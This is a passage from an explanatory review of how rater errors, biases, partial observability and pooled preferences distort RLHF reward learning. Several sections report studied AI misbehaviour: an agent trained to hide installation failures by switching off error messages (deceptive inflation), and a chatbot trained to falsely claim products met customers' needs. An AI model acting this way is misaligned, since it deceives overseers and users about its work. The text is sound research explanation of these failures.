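Biechy and colleagues overstate how closely this result matches their definition of confirmation bias. The definition requires the rate of false reports to approach 100% as the player approaches certainty, but the model's rate peaked at an expectation below 95%, the highest tested. Their fitted curve (γ = 0.15, C = 36, p = 1.17) also predicts only about 12% false reports where they observed 35%. The test shows that expectations can distort what this model reports, but not that the model would fall into the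 trap.

Studies of other models disagree about how common such behaviour is. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task, but almost none when the larger Qwen3-32B used extended thinking on one type of task. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models playing bandits tend to keep their early preferences because new evidence has little influence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), however, found that models did not become entrenched in their prior beliefs in simulated biochemical experiments. One small model is therefore a poor stand-in for human raters, or even for language models in general.

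### Testing raters with real evidence

For real people, Biechy and colleagues recommend low-stakes tests with the participants' consent and verifiable counter-evidence, rather than forced failures. They say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and damage their trust, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

In an honest version for RLHF, the developer could show raters verified evidence and ask them to choose again. Suppose a rater prefers a reply that says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. The developer shows them a reliable explanation of how air scatters light, then repeats the comparison. If the rater switches, their original choice probably came from a factual mistake, and the developer has good reason to prefer the new choice.

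If the rater does not switch, the result is harder to interpret, because they may be discounting the evidence, distrusting its source, or favoring the reply's warmer tone. The bandit test avoids this problem by assuming that every player wants high payoffs. A developer can't make a similar assumption about what raters want, because that is what the developer is trying to learn. The developer could rule out tone by using replies that differ only in the disputed fact. Asking raters separately which claim they believe would help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference.

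Experiments on debate show that asking people again can make their answers more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific topic, read an argument between two AI debaters, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers. After people had read both sides, more than four in ten answers were still wrong, so a rater who sticks to a mistaken answer isn't necessarily showing confirmation bias. This was a harder test than showing people verified facts, because one debater always defended the false statement. For verified facts, developers could draw on material such as the 121 expert-checked claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial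 Claims* (2025).

Another approach is to wait until the rater can see the consequences of a response. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who bought products on a chatbot's advice. When the customers rated the advice immediately, training made the chatbot falsely claim that products met their requirements, and the customers ended up worse off. When they saw the simulated result of the purchase before rating the advice, the chatbot learned to admit that no product was suitable. Seeing the result gives raters feedback they usually lack, though a rater with confirmation bias might discount a disappointing result too. A language model predicted the outcomes in the training data, so showing them to human raters would be honest only if the developer labelled them as predictions.

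One or two pieces of evidence will rarely be enough to classify an individual rater. Even for the extremely biased players in the bandit test, five forced failures gave only 75% accuracy. It is more realistic to look for entrenchment across a group. The average change in a rational person's belief should be zero, whichever way they lean at the start. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses violations of this principle to measure whether language models tend to update towards what they already believe. A developer could apply the same measure to raters' stated confidence before and after they see evidence, as long as the choice of evidence did not depend on their first answer.

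*Disinformation elicits learning biases* found that people gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback, and that by one relative measure the imbalance was larger when the source was unreliable. Raters might therefore ignore a correction from a source they doubt even if they would accept it from one they trust.

Raters can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as fatigue or annoyance at being asked again. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include timestamps, which could reveal whether raters change their minds more often late in a session. A control group that repeats the comparison without new evidence would show how many raters change their answers anyway.

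## Simulated raters with known errors in control tasks

To test a method against faulty feedback, researchers usually replace the human rater with a program. They fix the true reward, decide how the program will err, and measure how much true reward the trained system earns. Most of this work uses control tasks, in which a system learns to move a simulated robot and the rater compares two short clips of its behaviour.

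### The six raters of B-Pref

Early tests of this kind, including those of Christiano and colleagues, used a rater who never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around raters who do. Their program goes through four steps for each pair of clips:

1. If both clips earn less true reward than some threshold, it declines to answer.
2. If the two clips earn nearly the same reward, it calls a tie.
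3. Otherwise it picks a clip according to the Bradley–Terry model, with rationality β.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

In step 3, the program can give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. For a clip with H steps, it scores

Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t)

where r(t) is the true reward at step t. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, and with a smaller γ the early steps fade. The benchmark's six raters each change at most one setting of a perfect rater.

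| Rater | Setting | Behaviour | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always picks the clip with more reward | None |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs more often on close pairs | Noise |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of its choices | Noise |
| Skipping | Threshold for skipping | Declines to compare two poor clips | Abstention |
| Tying | Threshold for ties | Calls close pairs equal | Abstention |
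| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip | Bias |

Both thresholds are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves, and the skipping rater requires more reward from the clips. The stochastic rater has no such adjustment. Because β multiplies the reward gap, a rater with β = 1 errs more often in a task with small rewards than in one with large rewards, which makes its results hard to compare across tasks.

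Only the short-sighted rater is biased in a consistent direction, toward clips that end well. Clips in the benchmark's walking tasks have 50 steps, so the first step gets 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, of the weight of the last, and the final ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. Suppose one robot walks well for 40 steps, earning 1 per step, and then falls over, earning nothing more. Another lies still for 40 steps and walks well for the last ten. The first clip is worth 40 and the second 10, but this rater scores them at 3.4 and 6.5 and picks the second. The effect is milder in the manipulation tasks, where clips have 25 steps and the first step gets about 8% of the weight of the last.

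Even this bias may do less damage than one towards long answers. The reward model scores each step without using its position in the clip. If clips start at arbitrary moments, the same movement will sometimes come early, where the rater gives it almost no weight, and sometimes late, where it counts heavily. Much of the bias could then average out across clips, whereas a bias towards length favours the same answers every time. None of the six raters has a bias towards a particular kind of behaviour, such as a gait that looks impressive but covers little ground.

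### What wrong labels do to standard methods

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on four tasks. In two of them, a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot learn to walk. In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. To make the walking tasks comparable, they divided each robot's true reward by that of a robot trained directly on the true reward. For example, a robot that earns 760 when direct training earns 950 would score 0.8. For the arm tasks, they measured the share of attempts that succeeded.

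PrefPPO is Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of Christiano's method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. The other method, PEBBLE, reuses old experience by rescoring everything the robot has done so far whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE also normally begins by exploring without any reward, so that the first clips show varied behaviour, but they had PrefPPO do this too. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests, by a wide margin on the arm tasks.

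Both methods learned well from the oracle and from the two raters who sometimes abstain, and abstaining helped on the four-legged robot. Both often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. Treating each label as only 95% certain, a common remedy for wrong labels, barely improved PEBBLE's results with the mistaken rater.

The two failures have different causes. The stochastic rater chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model could learn the true reward gaps between clips. Performance probably fell because the methods had so few comparisons, at most 2,000 on the walking tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the mistaken rater errs on easy and hard pairs alike and produces labels that no reward function can explain. This rater picks the better clip in any pair 90% of the time. If clip A is better than B and B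 is better than C, the Bradley–Terry model implies from those two rates that the rater should pick A over C 98.8% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time.

### Filtering out the wrong labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model itself to find reversed labels and remove or correct them. A neural network tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual errors, so a label that the model finds surprising early in training is more likely to be wrong. RIME filters out labels whose surprise exceeds a threshold, which starts loose and tightens later. If the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.

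This kind of filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. Otherwise it will discard good labels, and the reward model will then train on the filter's mistakes. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration period to predict how novel each situation is. Novelty has little to do with the task, but in tests this worked better than starting the reward model from random values.

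The table compares RIME with PEBBLE when the mistaken rater reverses 30% of labels.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (reward) | 431 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking (reward) | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 22% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail (success) | 9% | 59% |

These gains are large but vary a lot between runs. RIME's success rate on the hammer task has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. RIME also needs more comparisons as errors become more common. With 30% errors, its success rate on the button-pressing task was 39% with 10,000 comparisons and 80% with 20,000. The hammer result used 80,000 comparisons. A program can supply that many labels for one movement, but it would be impractical to collect them from people.

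Cheng and colleagues also tested the benchmark's other raters, and their results fit the suspicion that short-sightedness is a mild bias in these tasks. When the short-sighted rater replaced the oracle, PEBBLE's reward on two-legged walking fell from 877 to 763. Its reward on the four-legged robot barely changed, while its success rate stayed near 100% on the button task and rose from 37% to 48% on the hammer task. With five runs per test, the differences on the walking and hammer tasks could be due to chance.

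In a further test with real people, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their comparisons, and PEBBLE did much worse. This is encouraging, but treating the 40% as an error rate assumes that the experts' function is the true reward. Some of the disagreement may have been about what a good backflip looks like.

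Later methods tolerate higher error rates. *TREND* (Huang, Levy et al., 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the 60% of labels that best match its predictions and passes them to the next model in a circle, so no model trains on its own selection. With 40% of labels reversed, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80% on the hammer task. *TREND* also gives the robot one to three expert demonstrations, and the robot then succeeds more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks.

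The demonstrations account for much of that success. On the button task with 40% errors, PEBBLE failed completely, exchanging labels between three models brought success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration gives evidence about the reward that does not come from the faulty rater. RIME still did worse when given the same demonstrations, so exchanging labels also contributes. The 60% setting equals the true share of correct labels at the highest error rate, and Huang and colleagues note that the best setting matches the estimated share. Anyone using real raters would have to estimate that share without knowing the true reward.

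B-Pref's simulated raters are still the usual test. *STAIR* (2025) asks raters to compare clips from the same stage of a task. It reports better results than competing methods with a rater who makes mistakes, and with a mixture of a short-sighted rater and one who errs 20% of the time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's errors to raters who approve or reject one clip at a time.

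### Why a filter can strengthen a bias

All of these filters treat the unusual label as wrong. This works when errors are random, because the correct label is then the most common one, but it fails when most raters make the same mistake.

Suppose the task is to move fast, but 80% of raters pick a robot that kicks its legs high over a faster one. The reward model soon learns to predict that high kicks win, so the labels that contradict its predictions are the correct 20% that favour the faster robot. On a batch of such pairs, keeping the 60% of labels that best match the predictions would discard every correct one. This filter would make the bias worse, because the share of training labels favouring high kicks would rise from 80% to 100%. Once the model is confident enough, RIME's reversal step could also turn correct labels into wrong ones.

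None of the studies above runs exactly this test, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) comes close. Its simulated raters make errors on particular kinds of pairs. Some confuse clips that look alike. Others make errors when one robot uses much more force in its joints than the other, or when the reward model is least certain which clip is better. The study also combines these patterns, and compares each with random errors at the same overall rate.

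Patterned errors usually harmed RIME more than random ones. With 10% of labels wrong, patterned errors led to lower reward than random ones in 83% of comparisons across the three walking and running tasks. On a running task with 30% errors, the robot earned a reward of 473 when the mistakes were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs the reward model found hardest. At 40% errors, the figures were 309 and 2. On two-legged walking with 30% errors, however, mistakes tied to joint force did less harm than random ones (625 against 363), perhaps because the filter could learn to recognise them.

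The errors on hard-to-call pairs are closer to bias than B-Pref's mistakes are. The program reverses every label in the group it targets, so asking the same questions again would give the same wrong answers. But it reverses them regardless of which robot is better, so the errors still don't favour any kind of behaviour.

Li and colleagues also report that methods without any filter often beat RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the tests on the running task, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. If the four methods compared were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so by that standard RIME did well on both walking tasks. It did badly on the running task, where it had only matched PEBBLE even in Cheng's original tests with random errors. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a filter designed for random errors does not reliably protect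 against patterned ones.

The share of wrong labels is also a poor predictor of the harm they do. In one test, a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing, yet the system trained on its labels lost only 201 points, compared with 2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked almost the same, where a wrong choice does little harm. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but the system trained on its labels lost 158 points, compared with 22 when the errors were random. The researchers ran each test only once for the larger models.

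*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human comparisons of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and found that the labels contradicted the task's reward in 60% and 55% of pairs. The paper treats this as noise, but random errors cannot push a large set of labels past 50% wrong, because a rater who guesses every time is still right half the time. Either the raters consistently preferred something the reward function does not reward, or that function is a poor measure of what they were asked to judge, and in both cases filtering out the contradictory labels would be the wrong response.

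### Learning how a person errs

A method can try to model errors instead of discarding them. Many combinations of reward and bias fit the same behaviour, so any such method needs assumptions from outside the data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make as few of these assumptions as possible. They used demonstrations, in which the learner watches someone act, rather than comparisons.

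They represent a person's planner as a neural network that predicts what the person will do, given a map and a set of rewards. Training can either fit the network to known rewards or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted actions match the observed ones. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and each adds one more assumption.

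The first algorithm assumes that the learner knows the person's true rewards on some tasks. It fits the planner on those tasks, then uses the fitted planner to infer the rewards on the rest. An RLHF developer could do something similar with questions whose best answers are known.

The second algorithm has no known rewards, so it assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated perfect agent and uses the planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts both together to fit the person's actual behaviour. Starting from near-perfect planning makes the search less likely to settle on the opposite explanation, in which the person has the reverse preferences and plans to avoid what they want.

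The test tasks were grids of 14 by 14 squares with walls, seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and moves that sometimes slipped sideways. Twelve simulated people walked through them. One planned perfectly, and five had biases:

- a naive procrastinator, who gives in to nearby temptations;
- a sophisticated one, who expects to give in and takes a detour to avoid them;
- a short-sighted walker, who sees only nearby rewards;
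- an overconfident walker, who underestimates the chance of slipping;
- an underconfident walker, who overestimates it.

The other six were the same people with random Boltzmann errors added. The researchers scored each method by finding the optimal plan for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring what fraction of the best possible true reward that plan earned. The averages below separate the people with random errors from those without.

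| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Same network, trained to assume a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Same network, trained to assume Boltzmann errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Exact calculation, assumes a near-perfect planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

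Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average when all the methods used the same kind of network. But using a network reduced the reward recovered. For the perfect walker, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered 87% to 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

The study's results support learning more than that suggests. The exact calculation easily beat the learned planners for most of the people who made no random errors, even though it had no information about their biases. But it recovered only 9% for a person whose sole fault was random error, while the learned planners did well for that person. The study does not report results for an exact calculation that allows for random errors, which would be the natural comparison.

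The second algorithm depends almost entirely on its assumption about people. Without the near-perfect starting point, it recovered 3% of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect walker's moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the versions that inferred useful rewards with the same kind of network. Developers often choose reward models by predictive accuracy, but doing so here would have meant choosing the version with almost worthless rewards.

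### When a known bias helps

If the learner knows the bias, errors can help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared how much an observer can learn from rational and irrational people when it has the correct model of each.

A rational planner calculates the value of a situation by adding, for each possible action, the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next situation, then taking the highest total. The study simulates biased people by changing one part of this calculation at a time. An optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes. Someone with an illusion of control treats chance events as more predictable than they are. Other simulated people discount the future too steeply, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or remember only the peak of an experience.

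The observer started with 64 equally likely reward functions in small random environments and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every type of bias except loss aversion, some strength of the bias let the observer identify the true reward better than rational behaviour did. With 30 observed actions, a strong optimism bias was the most informative.

The reason is that rational people with different goals often do the same thing. In one of the study's grids, the rational walker always detours around a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not there is a small reward nearby. A short-sighted walker goes for the small reward if there is one. An observer who knows the walker is short-sighted can therefore tell from its path whether it values the small reward, but couldn't tell this from the rational walker's path.

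The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way whichever reward function they had, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, when their reward function gave enough weight to speed. Their behaviour supplied half the information needed to identify the reward function.

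Boltzmann errors can also help because, as in comparisons, their frequency shows how much better one option is than the other. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases the rational policy provides no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann policy identifies it completely. They assume the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, and estimating those from real choices could take many observations.

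They suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. The idea is untested, and it would work only if people kept to the bias they had been taught.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

The advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues repeated their tests with an observer who assumed Boltzmann errors regardless of the person's actual bias. The inferences were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

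Evidence can make an inference worse when the observer assumes the wrong kind of error. Suppose a person can walk to a nearby reward or a distant one. One is worth 4 and the other 1, and the observer initially considers each equally likely to be the larger. The person is short-sighted and goes to the nearby reward in either case, so their choice carries no information. But an observer that assumes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 calculates that a person would choose the nearby reward 95% of the time if it were the larger and 5% of the time if it were the smaller. After seeing the choice, it assigns a 95% probability to the nearby reward being larger. Averaged over the two cases, its log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.55. Seeing the same choice again raises the loss to about 3.

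Even an imperfect model of the bias can help, however. In many of Chan's tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann errors. An observer who modelled short-sightedness as a fixed planning horizon also did better when the person actually had a steep discount rate. By the same logic, a learner that gave later steps more weight should cope better with B-Pref's short-sighted rater, even if it got the weights wrong. PEBBLE, RIME and TREND all weight the steps of a clip equally when they predict a rater's choice.

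*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the reward inferred from it is useless. The paper shows that no margin of error is safe in general, because one can construct tiny departures from the assumed behaviour that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies a condition under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

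The condition requires the log-likelihood of the observed choices to fall steeply enough in every direction as the reward function's parameters move away from the best fit. If the log-likelihood is nearly flat in some direction, very different reward functions fit the choices almost equally well, and a slight change in the choices can move the best fit a long way.

The effect is easy to reproduce with answers that differ in quality and length. Suppose quality has a true weight of 1 and length has none, and the learner fits both weights with the Bradley–Terry model. The training data has two kinds of pair. In both, one answer is better by 1, and that answer is longer by 1 in the first kind and by 0.9 in the second. Unbiased raters would pick the better answer 73% of the time in both. Now suppose a small unmodelled bias raises this to 75% for the first kind. The log odds become 1.1 and 1.0,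 and the only weights that fit are 0.1 for quality and 1 for length, so a shift of two percentage points moves almost all the weight from quality to length.

The same shift is harmless with better-chosen pairs. If the better answer is longer by 1 in the first kind of pair and shorter by 1 in the second, log odds of 1.1 and 1.0 give weights of 1.05 and 0.05. The two features no longer vary together, so the data determine each weight.

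Near-certain choices cause the same problem. If raters' agreement on a pair drops from 51% to 50%, the inferred gap changes by 0.04. If it drops from 99.9% to 98.9%, the gap changes by 2.4, and the effect of a one-point drop grows without limit as the starting agreement approaches 100%. Easy comparisons therefore reliably establish which answer is better, but give a fragile estimate of how much better it is.

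Even when the condition holds, it only keeps small errors in the model from becoming large errors in the reward. If the model leaves out a large bias, such as a strong preference for length, that bias still passes into the reward in full, no matter how well the developer chooses the pairs.

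## Raters who see only part of the behaviour, and raters who differ

Raters often see only a log or summary of what an AI agent did, so their choices depend on what they believe about the part they can't see. Their choices also depend on who they are, because people want different things, yet developers pool the choices. The reward model receives neither the raters' beliefs nor their identities as input, and the reward it learns can be biased even when raters are honest and careful.

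### Choosing by believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of an agent's behaviour. The return of a run is the total reward the agent earns in it. A rater looks at the log of a run, forms a belief about what happened, and averages the return over the possibilities. Suppose a successful run is worth 10 and a failed one −5. A rater who thinks a short log has an 80% chance of meaning success gives it a believed return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The rater then compares logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with believed returns in place of true ones:

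P(log 1 over log 2) = σ(β · (believed return of log 1 − believed return of log 2))

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. If what happens in a run fully determines its log, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns each run's believed return instead of its true return. Training then makes the agent's work look as good as possible to the rater.

A run that looks better than it is has an overestimation error, and one that looks worse has an underestimation error. Averaged over an agent's runs,

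believed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

If the trained agent looks better to the rater than the best possible agent but actually earns less reward, then overestimation must have risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the agent gains from the rater's false beliefs, whether or not it intends to create them. They call a fall in underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up real reward to make a good impression.

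### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card, for a reward of 1. It may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6.

A hidden failure leaves the same log as an agent that stopped after the drivers. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare how good each plan is, on average, with how good it looks to the rater.

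| | Stop after the drivers | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return, 50% chance of success | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Believed return, 50% suspicion | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| True return, 10% chance of success | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Believed return, 90% suspicion | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the best plan is to try it and log any errors. But if the agent hides errors, the rater can't tell from the log whether it stopped without trying or tried and failed. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so a rater who considers them equally likely expects a return of −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so the agent looks better when it hides failures. RLHF will therefore train it to hide them, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

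If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious rater would probably take this for a hidden failure, so the agent does better by overjustifying its behaviour, which here means attempting the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that it has nothing to hide.

Making raters more suspicious works only in some cases. When the chance of success is 50%, suspicion above 83% leads to the right plan because the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. When the chance is 10%, no level of suspicion makes the agent stop. Hiding errors always looks better to raters than stopping, because a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one.

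A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about each log, would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Their examples are small simulations, but they cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that language models develop similar behaviour when raters have limited time or information.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

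A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can do better than standard RLHF by looking for returns that, averaged over those beliefs, predict the observed choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs and choice probabilities they knew exactly. Two of their four tests were the cases in the table. In the other two, the agent installed a different package and could print a long success report that the rater preferred not to read. The corrected method chose the right plan in three of the four tests, and standard RLHF in none.

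The correction failed when the chance of success and the suspicion were both 50%. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so only the average value of those two outcomes can be inferred from the rater's choices. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely. The true reward is 10 for both, but rewards of 30 with error messages off and −10 with them on have the same average and so predict the same choices. An agent trained on these incorrect rewards would switch off error messages.

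In general, two return functions predict the same choices if their difference has the same average, under the rater's beliefs, for every log. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such differences, up to a constant, that some assignment of rewards to situations could produce. The example with the long success report has no ambiguity, so the choices determine the return of every run up to a constant. Ambiguity was also present in one of the three successful tests, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

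Taking beliefs into account can even make the policy worse. In one of the paper's examples, some of the return functions that fit the choices lead to a worse policy than maximising how good the agent looks. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Measuring beliefs would still be difficult, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long run. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that affect the reward, such as whether the installation worked.

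### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Raters who see a whole clip may still have to guess what the agent would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater should prefer the short road if they expect the trained car to drive perfectly, but the longer one if they expect it to drive badly, even if both clips show faultless driving.

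It is not always best for a rater to assume that the agent will behave perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated rater judged its paths based on an assumed rate of random moves. When half the moves were random, the trained agent's average return was −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed perfect control. When no moves were random, the return was 7.9 with a rater who knew this but only 1.7 with one who assumed that 30% were. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four rates tested, but at 10%, assuming perfect control worked better.

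To find out whether such beliefs affect real raters, the researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely and overtaking a slower car, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

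People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we paired people at random, one from each group, the person who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

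The result is good evidence that a short video can change people's choices, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in ordinary labelling. Attention and quality checks left only 146 participants, whom the researchers reduced to 46 per group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash might also have made people more cautious about driving in general, not just about this car. Participants' written comments do suggest that their view of the car changed, since GPT-4 gave lower safety and skill ratings to comments written after the crash video.

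Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or occasionally showing them its current behaviour during labelling. This could reduce raters' mistaken beliefs without requiring the developer to model them, although raters may not know how to interpret the technical information.

### Why pooling raters amounts to a Borda count

When developers pool comparisons from many people, the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such missing influence hidden context; other examples are the instructions a rater followed and the day of the week. They prove that standard fitting then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. Borda count is named after a voting rule that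 gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The proof is easiest to follow if raters compare every pair of responses equally often. Fitting adjusts the score r(a) of each response until no further change reduces the loss. At that point, for every response a,

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a over b)

The right-hand side is how often a actually wins, or its Borda count. The left-hand side is how often the reward model predicts that a will win, which rises with r(a). Responses that win more often must therefore have higher scores. (The paper adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists, but this does not change the order.)

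A response can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1, and the other 40% prefer B by 3. The average preference for A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B is better on average. If raters always pick the response they prefer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, A wins 60% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

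The assumption that raters make no errors matters here. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority picks A only 5% of the time. A then wins 46% of comparisons overall, so the reward model ranks B higher. At β = 2 the raters make fewer errors, and A wins 53% of comparisons. As in earlier examples, random errors give some information about how strong a preference is, but that information is unreliable when choices are pooled across raters.

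With more than two responses, even a majority is not enough. Suppose raters who never make errors also consider a response C. The majority ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

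A beats both B and C, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model therefore scores B about 0.3 above A. This ranking happens to match the average preference if the minority prefers B to A by 3. If the minority prefers B by only 0.1, the average preference favours A, but the raters' choices and the learned scores do not change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters always pick what they prefer, no method can always recover the order of the average preferences from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard fitting does recover the order when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition would not hold, for example, if raters agreed about plain factual answers but disagreed strongly about jokes.

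A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority in the example falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

How to combine different people's preferences, and whether to average them at all, is a normative question that more comparisons cannot answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the information matters greatly to a minority. Averaging preferences would protect that minority, but it would also give a lot of weight to people with extreme views. It also requires the strength of one person's preference to be comparable with the strength of another's.

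### A reward model trained on two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on hh-rlhf, the dataset in which crowdworkers had favoured agreement with users. Raters judged which response was more helpful in half of the comparisons, and which was less harmful in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instructions that applied to each comparison, so they are hidden context.

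The researchers scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each reward model gave the harmful response a higher score, and how often it predicted raters' choices on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
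|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the paper's method, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. The distribution should be wide if some raters would score a response highly and others very low. The cautious version ranks responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution, so it penalises any response that some raters are predicted to dislike strongly.

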